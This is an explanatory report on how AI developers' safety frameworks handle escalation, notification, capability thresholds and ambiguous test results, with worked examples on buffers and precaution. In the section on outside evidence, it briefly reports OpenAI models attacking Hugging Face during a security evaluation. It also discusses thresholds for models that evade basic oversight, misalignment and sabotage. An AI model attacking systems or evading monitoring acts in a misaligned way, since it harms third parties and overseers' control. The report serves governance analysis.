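# Escalation and Notification Rules in AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

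## What safety frameworks are and how a safety question moves upward

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it tests for, limits and makes decisions about severe risks from its most capable models. Other policies cover lesser harms. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, covers harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which applies to the Claude models, covers risks such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems.

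Much of a safety framework describes what a dangerous model could do and how to guard it. Frameworks also set rules for who must be told about a dangerous model and who may decide what to do with it. Suppose a test team finds, a week before launch, that a new model plans cyberattacks far better than its predecessor did. The testers usually cannot cancel the launch themselves. They have to escalate the question, which means passing it to a person or body with more authority inside the company. The company may also have to notify its board, a government or the public, which means informing them whether or not they have any power to decide.

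### Where the frameworks came from

The idea originated in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first developer to adopt it. Anthropic (2026) dates version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 19, 2023. That version paired capability levels with protections, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. It also made procedural promises, including one to appoint an officer for the policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

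OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, agreeing to publish frameworks of this kind. Four more have joined since. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, of which nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. All twelve had some arrangement for accountability, but METR recorded only whether an arrangement existed, so a vague intention to involve the board counted the same as a firm duty.

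Companies wrote the early frameworks voluntarily, and legislators then adopted the format. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to define measurable tiers of systemic risk. GovAI counts the voluntary frameworks among the foundations of the Californian and European rules and of New York's RAISE Act.

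A single document can sometimes both state a company's own commitments and address its legal requirements, but the two companies with the oldest frameworks keep these jobs partly apart. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices beyond what the law requires. (Microsoft also calls its main policy the Frontier Governance Framework.) Anthropic still calls its policy voluntary, says it may satisfy some regulatory requirements, and addresses the others in separate documents. Readers who want to know what the law requires of these companies therefore need to read more than the main framework.

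The table gives the main framework of seven large developers.

| Developer | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 15, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | no number in METR's list | on the list in December 2025 |
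| xAI | Risk Management Framework | no number in the list | on the list in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | no number in the list | on the list in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | no number in the list | on the list in December 2025 |

These entries go out of date quickly. METR listed version 2.2 for Anthropic and 3.0 for Google DeepMind, and both companies replaced those versions within five months, so the entries for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon may well be out of date too. OpenAI's entry is also provisional, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

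### From threat to decision

Most frameworks use the same line of reasoning, which runs from a threat to a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and finally a decision. OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons shows how these parts connect.

The threat is an account of how people would come to harm. In this case, terrorists without expert training use a model to build a known type of biological weapon. OpenAI then defines a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do to make that scenario much more likely. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat.

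OpenAI compares the help a model gives with that of the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would be compared with the last one, and none would ever look like a large step because each would offer only a little more help. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons similarly compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

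OpenAI uses indirect tests because it can't let a novice try to build a weapon with the model. It begins with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would indicate the model may have reached the threshold. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. If the automated scores leave doubt, OpenAI can add slower tests, such as expert probing or laboratory studies. Even then, it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to elicit the capability.

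Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capability. They include filters against misuse, monitoring of users and the model, containment, and protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. At OpenAI, a model that crosses the "High" threshold needs security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before deployment. A higher threshold, "Critical", marks capabilities that could open a qualitatively new route to severe harm. A model that crosses it needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

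The remaining decisions are whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether to go ahead.

A model can cross a threshold without being dangerous, because a threshold concerns capability and the danger also depends on much else. A crossing is a reason to examine the model more closely and strengthen protections. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

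Nor does a threshold have to concern one particular model. Part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is about the pace of AI progress as a whole, and Anthropic counts it as met if the company observes or expects a doubling of that pace, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling has a precise sense here: two years of ordinary progress in one. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at double pace brings 9 × 9 = 81. (Doubling the output of researchers would be a different and probably weaker condition.)

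No test of a single model can settle a question like that. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had tentatively concluded in a published report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The case matters for escalation because the trigger was a forecast, which a rule triggered only by test scores would have missed.

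### The path and the people on it

A safety question that is escalated all the way passes through six stages. Something triggers it, such as a test score or an incident. Specialists assess what happened, and executives decide what the company will do. The company then informs its board or an outside trust, then the government if a promise or a law requires it, and finally the public. Real cases skip stages or take them in another order, and most questions presumably end at the assessment.

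At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, reviews the evidence on risk and recommends safeguards. OpenAI Leadership, which in the framework means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions.

At Anthropic, safety questions go through the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The board of directors is above them. Alongside the board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees that elects board members and has defined rights under the policy. At Google DeepMind, internal review councils consider safety questions that the company's framework raises.

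OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026, shows how quickly a company can move from an internal conclusion to public disclosure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, described test results from "the past few days" and said the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

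OpenAI's own rules apparently did not require that early notice. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to release information about its results for major deployments, but it sets no deadline, and Astra had not yet been released. To its credit, the company told the public more, and sooner, than the framework required, but the framework would also have allowed it to say nothing for several weeks.

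### The five parts of a rule

One can see what an escalation or notification rule ensures by asking what triggers it, who has to act, whom they must tell, by when, and what happens if nobody acts. A sensible rule may still leave some of these questions unanswered.

OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "fast-track" clause for the rare case that "a risk of severe harm rapidly develops", such as when the company's understanding of a model's safety changes. The company "can request a fast track" so that the SAG deals with the report urgently. The SAG's chair "should also coordinate with OpenAI Leadership for immediate reaction as needed".

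The trigger is loose, because no score or event automatically counts as a rapidly developing risk. Somebody has to judge that one has arisen, and it is unclear who, since "we" might mean any employee or only a senior manager. Only the chair of the SAG has a definite role. The SAG and the company's leadership hear of the problem, but the clause contains no mention of the SSC, governments or the public. The timing is given only as "urgently" and "immediate", with no number of hours or days.

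The clause lacks the fifth part, a fallback such as an automatic hold on the model if nobody requests the fast track or the SAG does not finish in time. Elsewhere in the same appendix, OpenAI says that if the SAG is slow or silent, leadership can decide without it, including to launch, because the SAG has no power to "filibuster".

Drafting a rule this way can reasonably be defended, because emergencies are hard to describe in advance and a company is better off if it can act quickly without first meeting a long list of conditions. But outsiders can hardly ever establish that the company broke such a rule. A three-day delay would clearly violate a clause that gave the chair 24 hours to reach the chief executive, but it might be acceptable under one that calls for "immediate reaction as needed".

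### Two distinctions in the wording

Summaries of these policies often blur the difference between informing a body of a decision and needing its approval. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, contains an example of each. According to Anthropic's notes on the change, the company must now brief the LTBT regularly and get its approval for the choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, which periodically assess the overall risk of its models. Anthropic doesn't have to change its plans after a briefing, but it has to find another reviewer if the trustees reject one.

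Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's board may reverse a decision of the leadership, a power that fits neither description. The framework also gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for reports. Leadership does not have to wait for the board's consent, so the power to reverse is useful only if the directors learn of a decision while there is still time to undo it. A duty to inform the board, though it seems a weaker rule, can therefore determine whether the power to reverse works.

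The other distinction is between what a company says it will do and what it says it will try to do. In the introduction to version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic states that it will publish its Risk Reports online, with some redactions, and that it will "aim to" have credible outside parties review them. Under that wording, Anthropic would break its policy if it published no Risk Report, but not if it tried and failed to find a reviewer. It openly makes a similar distinction when it describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmaps, its public plans for safety work, as "not hard commitments" but targets against which it will grade itself. OpenAI's use of "can" and "should" in the fast-track clause gives it similar leeway.

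The strength of a promise can also vary with the capability of the models. The same policy's introduction presents outside review as an aim, but its section on automated research lists review by at least one expert and disinterested outside party among the things Anthropic "will" do. That section concerns the threshold that the company declared met in November 2026, so the review now seems to be a commitment.

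## What starts an escalation

Most safety questions start with a test result, so the timing of tests largely determines when a developer's executives can learn of a problem. Questions can also come from how employees use a model internally, or from evidence found outside the tests.

### Test schedules

Early frameworks tied testing to growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. Doubling both raises effective compute fourfold. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy (October 2024) called for a comprehensive assessment after each fourfold rise, or after six months of accumulated improvements from work that follows the main training run. The first version had allowed only three months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set the aim of evaluating models at every sixfold rise in effective compute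 and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for use.

The companies presumably added the calendar limit because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model a good deal with little extra compute.

Neither company's current framework contains a compute multiple. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs a new assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.

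Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, and some internal ones, as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The schedule therefore governs when Anthropic publishes, and the company chooses when to run the tests. A model released the day after a coverage date could go about seven months without appearing in a Risk Report, because the current report could take up to 30 days to come out and the next could take up to six months more.

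Anthropic promises to analyse a model separately, without waiting for its next regular update, in two cases. The first is when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from automated research or from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the second case, the analysis is due within 30 days of that determination.

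In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a newly released model triggered an update if it was significantly more capable than the models in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic refined the off-cycle rules in version 3.3, in May 2026, and the present wording also compares the new model with models that Anthropic has analysed elsewhere, for example in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. This spares the company duplicate work, but each new system card also raises the level of capability that the next model needs to trigger an update. A series of moderate improvements might therefore never trigger one, although Anthropic would have published something about each of them.

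### Scores that call for closer study

Before deployment, OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model that the framework covers. The SAG receives the results in a "Capabilities Report" whether or not they look alarming, so a planned deployment is enough to start an escalation. If no result passes the level OpenAI set in advance, the SAG may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. It can also decide that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and deeper tests.

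OpenAI also plans periodic in-depth tests to check its less intensive ones. If a company studied a model closely only after a high score, it would never discover that its less intensive test was missing something. The framework does not specify how often to run the in-depth tests.

Google sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. An alert threshold need not be a single score, since Google may also draw on expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, Google may just update the alert threshold.

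A company has good reason to reset an alert threshold if closer study shows that the alert goes off too early and wastes the attention of the people who must respond. But the option to change alert thresholds also looks suspicious, because a company could use it to avoid triggering an alert. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases at Google, which does not promise to publish its alert thresholds or the changes it makes to them.

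Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, released in 2024, Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" instead. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but would not by itself require them. Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for the stronger protections.

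### How a safety buffer works

The distance between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is the safety buffer. It has to be at least as large as the progress a model could make before the next test:

alert score = threshold score − largest gain expected between two tests

Google publishes no figures for its buffers, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 60 out of 100 on a hacking test, and the company expects models to gain at most 15 points between tests. The alert score is then 60 − 15 = 45. A model that scores 44 could reach at most 59 by its next test, but one that scores 46 could reach 61, so the company has to respond to the second model now.

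The company should base its alert score on the largest plausible gain rather than the average. If the threshold were 60 and the company set its alert at 52 because models gained 8 points on average, a model with 51 points could make an unusually large jump of 15 and pass the threshold unnoticed. The company may also want to leave room for better methods of drawing out a model's abilities. If a new technique could add 5 points to an existing model's score, the alert score should fall from 45 to 40.

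A longer interval between tests calls for a larger buffer, especially when progress compounds. Suppose that the length of task models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. Over *m* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4), which is about 1.7 for three months and 2.8 for six. If the capability threshold were 40-hour tasks, a company that tested every three months would need an alert at about 24 hours, and one that tested every six months would need it at about 14. A company that switched from three months to six but kept its alert at 24 hours could measure 23 hours in one test, trigger no alert, and measure 65 hours in the next.

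Google's glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, which fits poorly with a buffer of that size. A deeper problem is that its current framework sets no fixed interval between full assessments. The buffer is supposed to last until the next one, so the time it must cover depends on when Google decides that another assessment is due. Google says it may test more often, or adjust the alerts, if progress is faster than the buffer allows for.

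Anthropic's first policy set the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute. Testing at each fourfold rise would leave a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 at the next test. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024, explaining that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques and that, in one domain, it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

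### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026, Google added another kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for capabilities that could cause "significant" harm. Critical Capability Levels are for capabilities that could cause "severe" harm. A model that reaches an alert threshold may soon become dangerous enough to be a concern, while a model at a tracked level already is. Before releasing a model at a tracked level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable.

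Google has defined two of these levels. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives to actors with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. The level for "stealth and situational awareness" concerns a model that can learn about the setting it runs in and get around basic oversight. It applies once Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google promises to periodically assess the risk from misalignment for a model at this level, but does not say how often.

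*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the new levels because they start risk management before the harm could be severe. It also finds the definitions too loose. Google does not explain in practical terms where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, though this is the only difference between the tracked and critical levels for these weapons. It is also unclear which tests would show that a model had enough stealth and awareness. These objections seem right, and they matter more for a trigger than for a general statement of aims, because two reasonable testers could look at the same model and disagree about whether they have to raise it with anyone.

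Google has set no tracked level for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. Anthropic has set none for automated research, but it acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may make sense there.

### Use inside the company

A model can do harm before its release, particularly if employees let it run experiments, write security software or help train its successor. An escalation trigger tied to public release comes too late to catch harm from these uses.

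Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model the company is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This minimum is useful because staff can observe that a model is running research without human direction even if they disagree about how capable it is. They could still disagree about how many experiments make the work "large-scale", or how much human checking makes it no longer "fully autonomous".

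It is less clear whether such a model also triggers the 30-day update. It did in version 3.0, because the update applied to every internal model within the scope of the Risk Reports. The current update rule repeats the general test about significantly greater risks but omits the line about autonomous research. Anthropic probably still means to include these models. In either version, the 30 days run from the day Anthropic determines that a model qualifies, which could be well after employees start using it.

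Google uses "high-risk internal deployment" to mean use by employees in ways that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. If a model has reached a level for research or misalignment, Google must review its safeguards before such use begins. But Google promises a full assessment only for the first external release, so the framework doesn't guarantee one before high-risk internal use. Google may well notice that a model has reached a level before the full assessment, because it runs other checks during development and can draw on what it knows about how much its models speed up its own work.

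Google treats misuse differently. If a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, Google requires a review of its deployment safeguards only before external release, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse the model. This reasoning does not cover a model that attacks somebody on its own. For that risk, Google relies on the levels for research and misalignment.

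OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", even if they are only for internal use. OpenAI can also assess a version of a model during development if its forecasts suggest that the model might pose a severe risk before release.

OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. These changes of stage are easier to recognise than a substantial increase in capability. However, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) need not be involved, since OpenAI writes only that the review's determinations "may be reviewed" there.

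### Evidence from outside the tests

Some evidence comes from monitoring models as they work. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. It now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, as well as most other settings. Its monitors look for mistakes and unsafe behaviour in a model's actions and written reasoning, so they work better if the model writes down what it intends to do. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead, which may tempt less careful developers to monitor fewer of their models.

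Google has a similar rule for what it learns after release. If monitoring or an incident leads to a material change in a model's safety case (the written argument that the model's risk is acceptable), the revised safety case must go back to the internal body that reviews such arguments. A model that has passed review can therefore be reviewed again without a new test score.

Better ways to draw out a model's abilities can also make an old evaluation result obsolete. OpenAI watches for these methods and promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed". If it finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is failing, it promises to check it and review whether its safeguards are sufficient.

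Outsiders supply some of this evidence. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include a bounty programme that pays people who find ways around its models' refusals. Google may consider external evaluations after its own tests. In both cases, the company still decides whether a finding is serious enough to escalate.

Different kinds of evidence can combine, as they did in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments that had underscored the growing risk, the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. The Astra evidence fitted the existing rules well because it concerned a capability threshold. The incident was a less natural fit, since OpenAI's framework gives four examples of deployments that require assessment and none of them is a model that misbehaves during a test.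 The only remaining provision that might cover it was the fast-track clause, which is loosely worded.

### How triggers fail

Rules about new models work badly if development has no clear breaks, as when a developer trains one base model and then improves it every few weeks. Google counts all the resulting versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. To catch gradual change, it compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment. This is a good rule because ten small improvements can add up to a large change since that assessment, even if no version differs much from the one before it.

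OpenAI's rule is more awkward because it covers an incremental update if the update brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability, and the company needs some kind of test to learn whether the increase is significant. Google addresses this problem by running a lighter check on various versions of a model after a round of further training, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. This check can miss a narrow skill that the benchmarks don't measure, so Google may add short forms of its early-warning tests.

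A trigger can also stop working because models have become too good at the test. Once every new model scores close to 100, each one sets off an alert set at 45, and the score no longer distinguishes a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. Harder tests take time to build. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This replaced the threshold with a comparison to an earlier model, which avoids relying on a test that models have outgrown but leaves "clearly" open to interpretation.

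Most of the current rules depend on a word that the company has to interpret. Anthropic has to decide whether a model is "significantly more capable", Google whether an improvement is "material", and OpenAI whether an increase is "substantial". If the company decides that the word applies, it may face extra work, a delayed release or an unwelcome publication. Even when acting in good faith, a tired team close to a launch date can conclude that an improvement of uncertain size isn't significant.

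The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's basic design principle. GovAI values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. Anthropic provides two partial checks, both of which work only after the event. If it starts using a qualifying internal model between two Risk Reports, it must later explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, and some of them would presumably know if an important model were missing.

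### Why developers moved from fixed intervals to judgement

Anthropic's main complaint about the three-month rule was that it forced teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. The company extended the interval to six months after finishing a round of tests three days late in 2024. It made a similar argument for the coverage date in July 2026, saying it wanted to require more thorough Risk Reports without having to add very recent developments at short notice.

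Anthropic objected to specifying the tests in advance because a predefined test may miss a new risk, or may raise an alarm far below the level that matters. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that getting the board's approval in advance had become impractical. From version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. This broadened the trigger, since a team that could not make the case had a problem to report even if no test score was high.

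OpenAI explained in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it develop better models more often and with less additional training than before. A model may therefore become much more capable long before its effective compute has risen fourfold, which weakens the case for a compute multiple. The faster pace of releases also explains the reliance on automated tests, which a company can repeat for every release.

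These are good reasons to give up compute multiples and fixed lists of tests, but weaker reasons to give up a maximum interval. A company that finds three months too short can choose six, as Anthropic did, and still test earlier when it sees a need. Google and OpenAI state no maximum time between full assessments of a model. Anthropic has kept a six-month limit for its Risk Reports, so anyone can check whether one is late.

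## Deciding when test results are ambiguous

Closer study of a model often fails to settle whether it has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, after more than two years of running its policy, Anthropic wrote that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company had substantial doubt about whether they had passed it. The decision about how to treat such a model depends a good deal on whether the burden of proof falls on those who think it has crossed the threshold or those who think it hasn't.

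### Why tests leave doubt

Tests of dangerous capabilities tend to be more informative when a model fails them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Most of these tests are proxies, such as written questions about laboratory work. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide a novice through the work successfully, but even if it answers all of them, it might be of little use to someone whose cell cultures keep dying for reasons they can't describe.

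Some made-up numbers show how lopsided a test can be. Suppose a company thinks, before testing, that there is a 20 percent chance that its model has crossed the threshold. Models past the threshold score high on the test 98 percent of the time, but models below it also score high 60 percent of the time. The chance that the model is past the threshold is then:

after a low score: (0.2 × 0.02) ÷ (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 1.2 percent

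after a high score: (0.2 × 0.98) ÷ (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 29 percent

A low score makes it almost certain that the model is below the threshold. After a high score, the model is probably still below it, but the company can no longer say so with any confidence.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biological tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low. But it also thinks these tests alone don't support a strong argument that the risk is high.

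A single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so how much a low score can be trusted depends on how hard the testers tried. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) notes that other people may work much harder to draw out a dangerous capability than Google does when it assesses the risk, so its tests need to be conservative. Google makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automating that work than it does, so it can also look at how much its models have sped up its own researchers.

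A company could avoid proxies by watching novices attempt real laboratory work with and without a model. Anthropic supported a randomized trial of this kind, which appeared in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

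If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people and five people. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. The researchers estimated that the success rate on a typical single task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, but that interval was also wide, from roughly 0.7 to 2.6. Someone could cite the completion rates to argue that the models were harmless, or the single-task estimate to argue that they were a concern.

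A larger trial would help, but the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. Anthropic also says that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A clear finding that the old model helped novices would still be useful, because its successors would presumably help at least as much, but a finding that it didn't help would be weak evidence about the next model.

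### What the frameworks require in case of doubt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the company keep the weaker safeguards only if it could show that a model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, even allowing for unsurprising improvements in widely accessible techniques. Anthropic had to give a convincing account of the main threats and strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's likely resources couldn't draw those skills out, and to forecast informally how scores might rise before the next round of testing.

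If it couldn't show all this, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then upgrade to its next set of safeguards, the ASL-3 standard, and test whether the model needed the stronger ASL-4 standard. Anthropic noted in a footnote that a model might spend "a substantial period" in this position, neither demonstrably close to the threshold nor clearly below it. This duty was a full precautionary default, but it had a weakness, since Anthropic itself judged whether it had made its case.

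Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this default. It recommends that any developer whose models reach a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. The burden of proof is still on the developer, but it is now part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The policy also has no general rule for a model that might or might not have reached the threshold.

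The later revisions have not restored the default. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each Risk Report to discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, but Anthropic can meet this requirement by writing that it is unsure. Unless the LTBT requests an outside review, one is mandatory only for a significantly redacted report on a model that Anthropic "conclude[s]" has crossed the threshold for automated research. Doubt about whether a model has crossed that threshold therefore doesn't trigger a review by itself, although doubt was once enough to require stronger safeguards.

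Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against weapons that novices might build, whatever the next test shows, so ambiguous results matter less for that risk. This standing promise is more protective than a default because it applies without anyone having to admit doubt. Anthropic's threshold definitions also retain some caution. A model can reach the misalignment threshold if it is merely "plausible" that it could later carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences.

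OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It gives this past practice as an example of the "appropriate safety margins" that it builds into its decisions. OpenAI commits to having margins but not to any particular size, so it could treat the next doubtful model differently without contradicting anything it has written. OpenAI wrote this framework to satisfy California's law, which requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, but a description of past practice gives a regulator very little to enforce.

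A model that reaches one of Google's alert thresholds doesn't count as having reached the critical level. Google must study the model and plan a response, but the alert doesn't trigger earlier safeguards. If the assessment "indicates" that the model has not reached any level, Google deems the risk acceptable. The framework has no general rule for inconclusive assessments, though Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The exception is the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which applies whenever Google cannot rule out the danger.

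### When precaution pays

Whether a company should add safeguards to a doubtful model depends on the probability that the model is past the threshold, the harm that the safeguards would avert if it is, and the cost of the safeguards. With *p* for the probability, *H* for the averted harm and *C* for the cost, precaution pays when

*p* × *H* > *C*

and the break-even probability is

*p* = *C* ÷ *H*

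Suppose a model past the threshold would cause $4 billion of expected harm and the safeguards would prevent half of it, so that *H* is $2 billion. The safeguards cost $50 million, including engineers, computing power and the business lost when filters block legitimate users. The break-even probability is $50 million ÷ $2 billion, or 2.5 percent.

In the test described earlier, a high score meant a 29 percent probability that the model was above the threshold. The safeguards would then avert 0.29 × $2 billion = $580 million of expected harm for $50 million, so the company should add them even though the model is probably below the threshold. After a low score, they would avert only about $25 million of expected harm, and the company could reasonably leave them out.

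A company may be able to decide without a precise estimate of *H*, which nobody has. If *H* could be anything from $200 million to $20 billion, the break-even probability ranges from 25 percent down to 0.25 percent. For a model at 29 percent, precaution is justified throughout that range. At 1.2 percent, it is justified only if *H* is above about $4 billion, so the company would have to debate the size of the harm.

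The calculation also shows why a written duty is worth having. Most of the harm from a biological or cyber attack would fall on other people, while the developer pays for the safeguards. Suppose the developer expects to bear 1 percent of the harm, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Its share of the $2 billion is $20 million, which is less than the $50 million cost of the safeguards. A company that considered only its own finances would therefore not add them, even if it were certain that the model was past the threshold. Developers have other motives, but requiring safeguards by default when test results are ambiguous means that the public doesn't have to depend on those motives.

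### The decisions so far

The table lists decisions in which Anthropic or OpenAI publicly admitted to doubt, or came close to it.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High capability in biology and chemistry | OpenAI treated it as past the threshold |
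| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High capability in cybersecurity | OpenAI treated it as past the threshold |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Replacing an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic judged it not past the threshold |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic judged it not past the threshold |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical capability in cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out, then found that the model met it |
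| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Anthropic judged that the model had not met it |

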